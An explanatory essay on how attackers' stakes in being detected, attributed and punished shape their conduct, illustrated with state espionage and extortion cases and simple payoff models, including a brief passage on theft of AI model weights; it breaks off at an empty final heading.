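# How Willingness to Be Caught Shapes Attackers' Behavior and the Defenses That Work Against Them

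## What does it mean for an attacker to be caught?

People who break into computer networks differ in how much they stand to lose if they are discovered. Careto, a spying campaign against embassies, government offices and energy companies, had run for at least five years when the security company Kaspersky published a few details of it in a short blog post in early 2014. Its operators shut it down within hours, according to Middlebury's *Mask/Careto Unmasked, Shadowy Spanish Spybots Slink into Sunset*. The extortion group ShinyHunters, by contrast, seeks attention. In September 2026 it issued a public ultimatum over data stolen from the FBI. Waqas (2026), in *ShinyHunters Says FBI Data Won’t Be Leaked When Ultimatum Ends*, reports that the group later said it had never planned to publish or sell the data and that the ultimatum was marketing.

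Both groups were skilled, but they differed in what they stood to lose if discovered, which strongly affects which defenses work against them. An alarm may be enough to make a spy abandon an intrusion, but it will hardly trouble an extortionist who was about to write to the victim anyway. The threat of prison probably deters a hacker living in Amsterdam more than a military officer whose own government assigned him the work. Because "caught" covers several events that can happen years apart, it helps to separate them when comparing attackers.

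### From the first alarm to the burned tool

Being caught usually starts with detection, when the victim or a third party learns that an intrusion is happening or has happened. Detection can end a spy's operation, but it is part of an extortionist's plan, because victims have to know about a theft before they will pay a ransom. Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, reports in its annual review, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), that attackers told the victim about the intrusion in 44% of its 2025 ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all its 2025 cases. Espionage intrusions went undetected for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions, and the espionage figure leaves out intrusions that nobody has found yet. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes the same difference in terms of aims, with criminal groups seeking immediate impact and espionage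 groups seeking to stay in place.

Once defenders detect an attack, they learn to recognize the attacker's tools. An intrusion leaves behind samples of malicious software and the addresses of the servers that control it, and once these are shared, every other potential victim can look for them. An attacker who loses the future use of a tool, an access route, a server network or an agent in this way has burned it. Among the most serious losses is a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or the means of exploiting one. When the maker learns of the flaw, it can repair it for everyone. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, notes that attackers usually use zero-days sparingly. The builders of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used four or five, and Lin gives that number as one reason investigators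 suspected a state.

Burning an attacker's tools by exposing them hurts the attacker even when nobody knows whose tools they were. Rid and Buchanan, in a 2015 study of how investigators trace attacks, describe two espionage campaigns, MiniDuke and Icefog, that disappeared after Kaspersky published reports on them in 2013. The reports did not identify a suspect or even a suspected country. The people behind another campaign, NetTraveler, moved their control servers to Hong Kong and continued. Much of this history comes from Kaspersky's own staff, and "disappeared" can only mean that the known servers and programs became inactive, so the same people may have returned with new ones.

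### Who did it: a machine, a person or a sponsor

Attribution means working out which machine, person or sponsoring organization is responsible for an intrusion. Lin treats these as three separate questions and shows why with an invented case. Somebody is deleting files from a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who has no part in the attack. George controls her machine from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group run by Sergey. Sergey is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that something at the San Francisco facility was giving him trouble, but neither man mentioned hacking.

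Investigators can find Karen's machine by technical means, using an internet address and then a subpoena to her service provider. Those means are rarely enough to find George, because evidence from a computer does not show who was typing, and someone may have stolen his password. Investigators need other evidence, such as a question about the facility's security that he posted on a private forum. Lin calls the party ultimately responsible the adversary, and one could make a case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Log files cannot settle which it is, because the answer depends on how much involvement a government chooses to count as responsibility, which Lin regards as a political choice.

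The right answer also depends on what the victim wants to do. The administrator in San Francisco wants to stop the deletions, so he needs to identify the machine and can block Karen's computer regardless of who she is. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that hopes to prevent the next attack needs to identify the adversary, because a sponsor who loses George can hire somebody else.

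George and Ivan fear different things. George would lose an hour or two of work if he lost access to Karen's computer, but he could lose his freedom if he were identified. If Ivan did want the attack, he loses little when police arrest George, unless somebody can connect that dinner with the deleted files. He is protected by plausible deniability, a sponsor's ability to disown an operation without the evidence clearly contradicting him. Some attackers go further and run a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's work. Rid and Buchanan warn that language traces, such as the Spanish slang in Careto's code, are fairly easy to fake, though investigators still find them useful.

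### Public naming and punishment

An attacker can be identified without being publicly named. Public attribution is an open statement, usually by a government, that names who was responsible. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff treats the timing of such statements as a separate question that has become more important as states have become better at tracing attacks. Lin gives two reasons for keeping quiet: an accusation brings demands for evidence, which may expose secret sources, and it can bring demands for retaliation that leaders think unwise.

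Private companies keep quiet too. Kaspersky's 2014 report on Careto named no government. More than a decade later, former employees told the news site TechCrunch that Spain was behind the campaign, an allegation that heise online's *Criminal group "Careto" allegedly directed by Spanish government* and SC Media's *Spain reportedly behind Careto hacking operation* both relay. One of them recalled a strict policy against attribution and thought the company had not wanted to expose a government. If they are right, people outside Careto's sponsor had worked out who it was years before anyone named it publicly, and attackers often can't tell how much others have worked out about them.

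Attackers may be punished after being named, punished without being named, or never punished. In February 2013, Mandiant publicly tied a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, although it was unsure of the individual hackers' real names. The US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers fifteen months later. People who are charged may never be arrested, particularly if they live in a safe haven, a country whose authorities will not arrest or extradite them.

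ShinyHunters had less protection. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) records an arrest in Amsterdam on September 15, 2026 and a member in custody in Jordan by the end of that month. The group's leak site, with 161 entries, went offline. Meanwhile, the FBI called on the remaining members to come forward, and the group responded defiantly, as Arghire describes in *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (2026). On November 23 a new leak site appeared, which the security company Cyble judges to be the real group's. ShinyHunters sought the kind of publicity that ended Careto, and it took arrests to interrupt the group's business for some weeks.

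### Overt, covert and clandestine

A vocabulary for what attackers want others to know comes from the chip maker Intel. Casey (2007), in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks*, sorts attackers by "visibility", the extent to which they intend to hide or reveal their identity:

- **Overt:** the attacker acts deliberately, and others know the attacker's identity before or during the attack.
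- **Covert:** the victim knows about the attack when it happens or soon after, but the attacker intends to remain unidentified.
- **Clandestine:** the attacker intends to keep both the attack and his or her identity secret.

Casey adds a "don't care" class for attackers who have no rational plan, decide on the spot, or don't consider secrecy important.

These classes correspond to the stages of being caught. A clandestine operation fails once the victim detects it, although its sponsor may still hope to stay unidentified. A covert operation can succeed despite being detected, but fails if its sponsor is identified. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures was covert. The intruders announced themselves on the company's computers as the "Guardians of Peace", and the US government had to work out that North Korea was responsible. An overt attacker gives up avoiding both detection and attribution, so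 he can only still hope to avoid punishment, whether imprisonment or another penalty.

Most extortion is covert, and Casey puts the organized-crime boss in that class. But an extortionist, unlike a spy, has to get people to believe him. In November 2026 a gang called The Gentlemen started a public countdown against the chip company Nvidia, and Naprys (2026), in *Nvidia ransom demand*, found that the gang had shown no proof of a breach. ShinyHunters has had to compete with impostors who use its name. Cyble told them apart partly by the cryptographic keys that the real group uses to sign its messages. The group's members try to make the brand identifiable while keeping their own identities hidden.

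States also sometimes want credit for an attack. Lin points out that a government may be sloppy on purpose to show a rival what it can do, and that US Cyber Command has shown interest in "loud" weapons that identify their owner.

### What an attacker could lose, and how readily it gambles

An attacker can want secrecy without having much to lose if caught. A spy needs secrecy to keep reading a victim's mail, but might lose only that access if the victim noticed. Careto's operators seem to have had more at stake. Kaspersky (2014) found that they wiped their log files instead of just deleting them, and called such care "not normal for cyber-criminal groups". Wiping logs doesn't save an operation that has been discovered, but it does make it harder to find out who ran it.

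Attribution sensitivity is how much an attacker stands to lose from being identified. It differs from risk tolerance, which is how willing an attacker is to risk a loss of known size. Suppose two intelligence services each want to read a foreign trade ministry's email. Each sees a one-in-ten chance that the ministry will identify it, in which case its country would lose a trade agreement worth billions. The head of one service calls the operation off, and the head of the other approves it. The services have the same attribution sensitivity because the same agreement is at stake, but the second has a higher risk tolerance.

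Now suppose the bolder service belonged to a country that had no trade with the victim and no prospect of any. It would presumably approve the operation again, but mostly because it had little to lose rather than because it was daring. A defender who sees a brazen intrusion cannot tell whether the attacker is daring, has little to lose or has misjudged the odds. In a calculation of expected payoff, the attitude to risk, the size of the loss and its probability are separate terms, and they respond to different pressures. The victim might deter the isolated country by finding something to threaten, while the daring service already knew what it could lose and went ahead.

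An attacker's willingness to be caught is also distinct from its skill, budget and patience. Rid and Buchanan observe that an attacker's efforts to cover its tracks can reveal its intentions, its fear of reprisal and its sophistication, so a wiped log could be evidence of any of the three. They also found that intrusions from China, as of 2015, were often less technically advanced but unusually persistent, even after a public report had uncovered sensitive details. Unit 61398's hackers showed patience without a lasting fear of exposure. They stopped for 41 days after Mandiant's report and stayed below their normal level of activity until nearly 160 days after it. Casey accordingly records visibility separately from skill and resources, whereas the scale that AI companies usually use to plan the protection of their models, from the research organization RAND, ranks attacking operations by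 resources and skill.

### Deterrence, and the case of model weights

Defenders can discourage an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, and deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with consequences afterwards. Denial works even when nobody knows who the attacker is. According to Lin, punishment requires the defender to identify the adversary and make a threat that the adversary believes and finds too painful to accept. The adversary must also expect a tolerable outcome if it holds back. The defender does not need to be certain who carried out the attack. Attackers cannot be sure of staying anonymous either, and Lin argues that this risk is what makes deterrence possible. Rid and Buchanan caution that attackers may stop fearing identification if it repeatedly has no consequences.

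When the target is an AI model, it matters a good deal whether the attacker is caught before or after copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. (Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, copies some of its abilities without taking the weights, and Mandiant reports that attackers already use it.) Copying leaves the owner's weights in place, and an alarm that sounds after the copy has been taken cannot get it back. The prospect of an alarm may still deter thieves who fear being identified, but thieves with no such fear must be stopped before they finish copying.

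## How does the chance of being caught enter an attacker's decision?

One way to compare attackers is to write down what each of them expects to gain and lose. The expected payoff of an attack is the sum of its possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. A simple version for a computer intrusion is

U = sV − C − d(B + aP)

where U is the expected payoff and the other letters mean:

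- **s:** the chance that the attack succeeds
- **V:** the value of the prize
- **C:** the cost of preparing and carrying out the attack
- **d:** the chance that somebody discovers the attack at any time, during it or afterwards
- **B:** the value of the tools, servers and access that discovery would burn
- **a:** the chance that investigators who know of the attack attribute it correctly
- **P:** the penalty that follows attribution, such as prison or a lost trade agreement

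B is separate from a and P because discovery can expose and devalue an attacker's tools even when no one attributes the attack, as happened with MiniDuke and Icefog. P measures how sensitive the attacker is to attribution. The formula treats P as fixed, although the victim can choose whether to accuse and retaliate. Game theorists model that choice separately.

### Three attackers with different things to lose

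The example below involves a spy service, a ransomware crew and a hacktivist. The crew locks or steals a company's files and demands money for them. The hacktivist breaks into computers to make a political point and wants the credit. The figures are invented for illustration and use arbitrary units.

| | Spy service | Ransomware crew | Hacktivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (success) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
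| V (prize) | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| C (cost) | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| d (discovery) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| B (burned tools) | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| a (attribution) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P (penalty) | 40 | 2 | −2 |
| **Expected payoff** | **8** | **6** | **2** |
| Payoff if d doubles | −24 | d is already 1 | d is already 1 |
| Payoff if a rises to 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Payoff if s halves | −17 | 1 | 1 |

The spy service has a 0.5 chance of winning a prize worth 100 and spends 10 on the attempt, so its expected gain is 40 before accounting for discovery. Discovery would burn tools worth 60 and bring a 0.5 chance of attribution, which carries a penalty of 40, so the average loss would be 80. At a 0.4 chance of discovery, the expected loss is 32, which leaves a payoff of 8. The service therefore attacks, but it should not if the chance of discovery rises above 0.5. Making attribution certain would only reduce the payoff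 to zero, a smaller effect than doubling the chance of discovery, because most of the expected loss comes from the tools, which are burned whether or not the attack is attributed.

The ransomware crew has to announce itself to get paid, so its d is 1. Its tools are cheap to replace, and it expects only a small penalty. Even if investigators were certain to identify it, its payoff would fall by only 1. A government would have to raise the penalty from 2 to 14 to stop the crew by punishment alone if attribution stayed at 0.5. Halving the crew's chance of success would cut its payoff by five sixths.

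For the hacktivist, the penalty P is negative, which makes it a reward. Certain attribution raises his payoff from 2 to 3, so a victim who publicly blames him helps him. This holds only while the credit goes to an alias. If police could link the alias to him and arrest him, P would become positive.

How much an attacker stands to gain is a poor guide to its willingness to risk being caught. Here the spy service seeks the largest gain but is the easiest to deter, because it uses the most expensive tools and has the most to lose if someone identifies it as the attacker.

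### Alarms that come in time and alarms that come late

The effect of an alarm on an attacker's decision depends on when it sounds. If defenders can still stop the attack, the alarm lowers s, the chance of success, which matters to every attacker. An alarm that sounds after the attacker has what he came for only raises d, the chance of discovery.

Suppose a new monitor interrupts half of the intrusions that would otherwise have succeeded. The spy service's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Each interruption is also a discovery, so if 40% of the interrupted intrusions would have come to light anyway, the chance of discovery, d, rises from 0.4 to 0.55. The expected payoff drops from 8 to −29. If the monitor instead detects the same intrusions an hour too late to stop them, the chance of success stays at 0.5 but d still rises to 0.55. The expected payoff is then −4, which is still low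 enough to deter the service.

With the ransomware crew, the hour makes all the difference. The timely alarm cuts its payoff from 6 to 1, and a monitor that interrupted more than 60% of its otherwise successful attacks would make the attempt a losing one. The late alarm leaves the crew at 6, because its d cannot rise any further. The hacktivist falls from 2 to 1 with the timely alarm and stays at 2 with the late one. (He remains above zero partly because the formula gives him publicity even for a failed attack, which is probably generous.)

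Brantly (2012), a political scientist, takes a similar view of timing in *The Decision to Attack*, which models how states decide to launch cyber attacks. He argues that during an attack, noticing it and identifying its target matter more than learning who is behind it. He gives the example of Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian nuclear facility. Israel probably did not care that Syria knew who had entered its airspace, he writes, because by then Israel had the benefit it wanted.

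Many real intrusions fall between the two kinds of alarm. A spy who reads a ministry's email gains a little every week, and an alarm in the tenth week stops the spying but leaves the spy with the first nine weeks of mail. Discovery then also lowers V, and the earlier it comes, the more it lowers it. Brantly expects an attacker's anonymity to erode the longer an operation lasts, so a spy who stays longer gains a larger V but faces a higher d. A thief who needs one file can leave before d has risen much.

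### Attackers who like risk and attackers who don't

The attackers described so far are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages. They would see a sure loss of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equally bad. Real people often prefer one or the other, and their preference affects whether a government should try to catch more attackers or punish them more harshly.

In *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), the economist Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offense when they expect more satisfaction from it than from other uses of their time. Suppose an offender gains 10 from a crime and faces either a 10% chance of a fine of 50 or a 50% chance of a fine of 10. He keeps 5 on average under either policy. Under the first, he usually keeps 10 but has a 10% chance of losing 40 overall, while under the second he ends up with either 10 or nothing. An offender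 who likes risk prefers the first policy's wider spread of outcomes, so the smaller, more likely fine deters him better. The large, rare fine is better at deterring an offender who dislikes risk.

Becker proves that, in general, a given percentage increase in the probability of punishment deters more than the same percentage increase in its severity if, and only if, the offender likes risk. For risk-neutral offenders the two work equally well, and for risk-averse ones severity works better. Judges had long said that probability mattered more, and early statistics on seven American felonies usually supported this view. Becker concluded that offenders liked risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced.

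This matters for governments that rarely catch hackers and hope long sentences will make up for it. Catching people is expensive. By Becker's reasoning, if offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and punish those few extremely harshly. With offenders who like risk, the harsher punishment doesn't make up for the lower chance of being caught.

Even if certainty of punishment deters criminals more than severity, it doesn't follow that they like risk. *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences* (Klick and Mungan, 2014) points out that criminals in Becker's model keep their gains even when caught. If they instead lose part of the loot, a higher chance of capture increases both their expected fine and their expected loss of loot, while a higher fine increases only the former. Even a mildly cautious thief can then fear certainty more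 than severity. The same holds if the measures that catch more criminals also stop more crimes partway through. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2015) shows that offenders who care less about money they will receive later can also respond this way without liking risk.

The imaginary spy service shows a similar effect. Doubling its penalty lowers its payoff from 8 to 0, while doubling its chance of discovery lowers the payoff from 8 to −24. Discovery has the larger effect because it also makes the service's tools useless, a loss that a harsher penalty doesn't change. The service is risk-neutral, so an observer who saw it respond more to discovery than to punishment would be wrong to conclude that it seeks risk.

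Klick and Mungan distinguish police on the beat, who interrupt crimes, from investigators, who mostly raise the chance of punishment later. They find that prevention is the better value when criminals tend to keep their gains. Data thieves tend to keep theirs, because police can seize stolen cash, but seizing a copied file does not prove that no other copy exists.

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), a rival account of choice under risk, proposes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than simply liking or disliking risk. People are usually cautious about gains, often willing to gamble over losses, and more sensitive to a loss than to a gain of the same size. They also give small probabilities too much weight and larger ones too little.

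On this account certainty can matter more than severity for ordinary people too, because a second ten years in prison adds less dread than the first ten. But people would also give a one-in-a-thousand chance of arrest more weight than it warrants, so a rare but terrible punishment might deter them more than it would deter Becker's risk-seekers. The theory also allows the same attacker to be cautious at one time and reckless at another. A spy may be careful before he breaks in, then take wild chances to avoid losing his access once he regards it as something he owns. Experiments have only begun to test which account fits hackers better.

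### When to use a weapon that won't keep

The value of burned tools, B, depends on how long they would otherwise have kept working. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) treat a weapon as perishable. Its owner knows today's stakes but not next year's, and must choose between using the weapon now and saving it. The choice depends on two probabilities. "Persistence" (p here) is the chance that the weapon will still work next year if it isn't used now. "Stealth" (q here) is the chance that it will still work next year if it is.

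Let R be what a working weapon will be worth next year. Let w be the discount factor, which converts next year's gains into today's terms: at 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. Using the weapon today brings today's stake plus wqR, and waiting brings wpR. The owner should therefore attack when

stake > w·R·(p − q)

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker destroys by using the weapon now, and it plays the same role as dB in the payoff formula. Suppose w = 0.9 and R = 100. If a weapon has a 0.9 chance of surviving unused (p) and a 0.5 chance of surviving use (q), the threshold is 36, so its owner ignores any target worth less than that. Suppose the software's maker then announces a patch. Some victims will be slow to install it, but p still falls to 0.2 and q to 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 9. A target worth 20 therefore becomes worth attacking only after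 the announcement. If anything, holding R at 100 understates the drop, because a weapon near the end of its life is also worth less next year.

The spy service from the earlier table reacts in the same way. If the announcement cuts the value of its tools from 60 to 10, its expected payoff rises from 8 to 28. An alarm that doubles its chance of discovery then lowers that payoff only to 16, so the service still attacks. The same alarm would have kept the service out a week earlier, even though the service's character and the penalty it faces have not changed.

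Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the decision with a die, where a roll from 1 to 6 sets each year's stakes. They first assume that using the weapon halves its chance of surviving the year. If the weapon's persistence, its chance of lasting the year unused, is only 10%, the best policy is to attack on any roll. If it is sure to last, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or higher. Stealth, the chance that the weapon survives use, has the opposite effect. With persistence held at 80%, raising stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1, because the attacker is less likely to lose the weapon by using it.

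An attacker's decision also depends on how much the stakes vary over time. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers can expect about the same return every year, so he should use any weapon he has as soon and for as long as he can. A state may face one crisis in a decade that matters more than all its ordinary business, which makes it worthwhile to save a weapon for that crisis. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when little is at stake, because an adversary may be saving its best weapons.

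It is less clear how well the model fits real cases. Their main example is Stuxnet. They judge its persistence low, because it relied on four zero-days and losing one could have spoiled it, and its stealth fairly good, because it went undetected for 17 months. Since the stakes were also high, the best choice under the model is to use it at once, which apparently happened. But they also cite evidence that other researchers rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. If Stuxnet's four flaws were equally obscure and independent of one another, the chance that all four would stay unknown for three years was above 80%. That doesn't look like low persistence, although browser flaws may be a poor comparison.

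The model can also explain too much. China's army kept spying on American companies when there was no major crisis, which suggests a low threshold. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its tools to stop working soon, or may have expected many victims not to notice. Nobody outside the army can tell which explanation is right, and each would call for a different response from defenders. Axelrod and Iliev also report a case outside computing that clearly doesn't fit the model. In 2010 China cut off exports of rare-earth metals to Japan during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, and importing countries then invested in other supplies. Under the model, China should have saved the cutoff for a time when more was at stake.

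### Putting figures on detection

To use such formulas for a real decision, a defender needs numbers, which adversarial risk analysis can supply. The defender models the attacker's decision, treats the attacker's beliefs and preferences as uncertain, and draws them at random many times to see how often an attack looks worthwhile to the attacker. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a simplified and partly disguised case, a Spanish document-management company with 60 staff. A competitor is considering flooding the company's website with traffic to knock it offline and take its customers, and can make up to 30 attempts.

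They put the competitor's chance of "detection" at 0.2% per attempt, based on expert judgment. They use "detection" to mean that somebody identifies the competitor, so their figure corresponds to d × a. Being identified costs the competitor an average of €2.43 million: €1.5 million from a temporary ban on trading, €550,000 in damage to reputation, €350,000 in compensation and penalties, and €30,000 in legal costs. They also assume that the competitor likes risk.

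The risk of being identified therefore costs the competitor about €4,860 per attempt on average, roughly six times the €792 he pays to rent hijacked computers for a day. The company estimates that it would lose €1.5 million of business after five to eight days offline. At that rate, an average four-hour outage would move between €31,000 and €50,000 to the competitor. Identification would have to be about six to ten times more likely to deter a risk-neutral competitor from a single attempt.

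In the simulation, only the largest traffic-absorbing service, with a capacity of 1,000 gigabits per second, deterred the competitor from attacking. His attacks averaged 5 gigabits per second but sometimes got past a service rated at 10, so he always attacked at least once when the company had anything smaller than the largest. The largest service stopped him by lowering s. The simulation didn't test whether a higher chance of identification would also have stopped him, because Rios Insua and colleagues gave the company no way to buy one.

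Little evidence supports the 0.2% figure. Rios Insua and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2016, when the bureau's internet crime center received almost 300,000 complaints, investigated 73 and prosecuted two. A rate of 0.2% is about eight times the share of complaints the center investigated and 300 times the share it prosecuted. Those shares aren't accurate estimates either, because the complaints cover many kinds of internet crime and other authorities also bring cases.

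Brantly's figures are no firmer. He lists the chance that a state stays anonymous in eight kinds of attack, from 99% for propaganda down to 50% for tampering with hardware, and calls the numbers "anecdotal and assumed". He gives 85% for a traffic flood launched from many computers, which leaves a 15% chance of losing anonymity, 75 times the figure in the Spanish case. Part of the gap comes from Brantly's broader definition, which counts anonymity as lost if the victim notices the attack, works out its target or identifies the attacker. Because he lacks data, Brantly sets anonymity to 100% at the start of his model of state decisions.

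Measured quantities have problems too. Axelrod and Iliev suggest using the average duration of zero-day attacks, 312 days, as a guide to stealth, but that average includes only attacks that somebody eventually found. They call estimating their own parameters an open problem, and they consider the gains and losses from using a weapon the hardest part. An attacker bases his decision on his own guess about d, which may be higher or lower than the true chance.

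Not knowing these chances is a serious problem for the imaginary spy service, because its decision flips when the chance of discovery passes 0.5, and no published estimate could show whether a real service is above or below that threshold. The ransomware crew's decision doesn't depend on them, because with the penalty and tools it has in the table, its expected payoff stays at 5 or above whatever the chances of discovery and attribution are.

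## Why do some state hackers avoid exposure while others accept it?

When a victim finds a spy service in its network, the service usually loses more than its access to that network. It may lose the zero-day it used to get in and the implant, a hidden program it left behind to carry out its orders. It may have to abandon its relay servers, which disguise where its traffic comes from. If the service used the same tools or servers elsewhere, it can also lose access to victims who had noticed nothing.

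In 2015, Kaspersky exposed a group it called Equation, quite likely a division of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Once investigators knew the group's code, they spotted it in important targets all over the world, as Buchanan recounts in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*. Shared relay servers can also be lost all at once. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a relay network and a scanning platform built by a Chinese contractor group that operated from 2018 until June 2026. The company behind the group worked for both the army and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy service. Any clients who shared the network lost it together when the US Justice Department seized its domains in August 2026.

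Services can lose human sources in the same way. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Iran and China had uncovered the internet system the CIA used to communicate with its agents, and that more than two dozen sources died in China in 2011 and 2012. The system used websites disguised as ordinary ones. In 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, identified 885 of these disguised sites by starting from a single one.

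Diplomatic losses vary more. In September 2013 Brazil's president postponed a state visit to Washington after leaked documents showed that the NSA had spied on her. Three months later Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined the American bid. But when hackers took the personnel records of some 22 million people from the US government, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said in 2015 that you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese. Brazil was a friendly country from which the United States wanted something, whereas rivals expect to be spied on and have less goodwill to withdraw.

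### What it costs to replace a zero-day

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured how long zero-day flaws last. They studied records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) from a private group of developers. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile.

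Judging from these figures, a zero-day seems worth hoarding, but losing one also seems bearable. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Ablon and Bogart conclude that a few spares may be enough, and that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown disagrees about the lifespans, putting the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. The exploits that RAND's developers had bought from outsiders lasted 1.4 years on average, near Brown's figure. Perhaps several people are already hunting for the flaws that reach the market. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's sample is small and may be unusual. RAND's study also counts public disclosures, so it would miss a rival service that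 found the same flaw and kept quiet. Neither estimate separates exploits that spies used heavily from those they kept in reserve.

Replacing cyber weapons is still expensive. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* estimates that the Marine Corps would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. Flaws in the network software and equipment that businesses and homes use lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other products. This is well below RAND's earlier average, partly because the study could count only flaws that somebody had found and repaired.

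A large intelligence service can afford to replace the software flaw it used to break in. But money can't undo the loss of five years' access to a foreign ministry or the death of an agent, so the flaw may be the smallest loss when an operation is exposed.

### Why skilled hackers use ordinary tools

A service can limit its losses from exposure by risking less. Buchanan argues that capable states have good reason to use "the least sophisticated capability that will get the job done". A service doesn't have to develop public tools itself, and they make attribution harder because many people use them. An investigator who finds one also learns little about the service's other operations.

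Equation's operators saved their best tools for a few targets. One of their programs hid in the internal software of hard drives, where it survived even if the owner wiped the disk. Researchers believe the group used it only five times. The operators of another toolkit, Project Sauron, used different servers and techniques for each victim and stayed out of public view for at least five years.

A crude intrusion is therefore weak evidence about who carried it out. The intruder may be a beginner, or a highly skilled intelligence service that didn't think the target was worth better methods. Victims' descriptions don't help identify the intruder either. The British telecoms company TalkTalk called one of its 2015 breaches "significant and sustained", but the people police arrested were three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

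A service can also take more risks when the tools it could lose are easy to replace. Which tools are at risk depends on the operation rather than the service, so the same officers might abandon one intrusion at the first sign of detection but continue another despite similar signs.

### Caution in the SolarWinds operation

In 2020 hackers hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The US government later blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the tampered update, but the hackers exploited it against only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

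The hackers had good reason to pass up so many potential victims. Suppose each victim they actively spy on has an independent 0.1% chance of noticing. With 100 victims, the chance that at least one notices is about 10%. With 18,000, it is practically certain, and the first victim to notice warns all the others.

The hackers were just as careful in the rest of the operation. The back door stayed idle for up to two weeks after installation, checked for security software and made its traffic look like Orion's own. Microsoft found that the hackers had prepared separate tools for different machines, so a sample from one machine would be little help in searching another. Once they had another way into a network, they often removed the original back door.

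The campaign ran for about nine months after the first tampered updates went out. It ended because the hackers also stole from FireEye, a security company, whose staff noticed an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. An intelligence service that cared only about staying hidden would probably have avoided a company that investigates hacks.

The SVR's caution didn't last. In May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds hack was discovered and a month after Washington publicly blamed the SVR for it, Microsoft reported that the same group had sent deceptive emails to about 3,000 accounts at more than 150 organizations. The group sent them through a mailing service used by the US foreign aid agency. Email on that scale is bound to attract attention, but the group had lost its best covert access, so it may have had less to protect.

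### Two Russian services in one network

In 2016, two Russian groups were inside the US Democratic National Committee's computers at the same time. The security company CrowdStrike found that one had been there since the summer of 2015 and the other since April 2016, and saw no sign that they were cooperating. The US government tied the second group to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Investigators generally attribute the first to the SVR, the country's foreign intelligence service.

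The SVR group read what it stole and kept quiet, while the GRU published what it stole. Stolen emails can't embarrass a candidate until voters read them, so the GRU's plan required people to learn of the theft. The GRU still tried to hide its own role by publishing some of the material through "Guccifer 2.0", a persona who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker and who appeared the day after CrowdStrike blamed Russia.

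Much of the contrast between the SVR and the GRU comes from the work they do. The SVR mainly collects secrets, while the GRU also sabotages and leaks. But a GRU team was careless even in ordinary espionage. In April 2018, Dutch officers caught the team in a car outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. One man had kept a taxi receipt for a ride from a GRU building to a Moscow airport. The men carried diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane home. Because the penalty was so mild, they had less reason to be careful.

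Each service has also behaved like the other. In 2014 defenders tried to expel the SVR's group from the State Department's email system, and the hackers fought back for control. The NSA's deputy director later compared the fight to "hand-to-hand combat". In terms of prospect theory, the hackers may have come to regard the access as their own. In 2021 France's cybersecurity agency reported that intruders had quietly spent up to three years in the networks of French companies that used the monitoring software Centreon. The agency found similarities to Sandworm, the GRU group best known for destructive attacks.

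Experience may also lead services with the same odds of being caught to behave differently. Brantly (2021), in *Risk and uncertainty can be analyzed in cyberspace*, argues that states have little history from which to estimate the risks of hacking, so they learn as they go and draw different lessons from the same events. For example, one service might take a rival's expulsion from a network as a warning, while another might notice that the rival was back within the year and worry less about being caught.

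### North Korea hides until the money has moved

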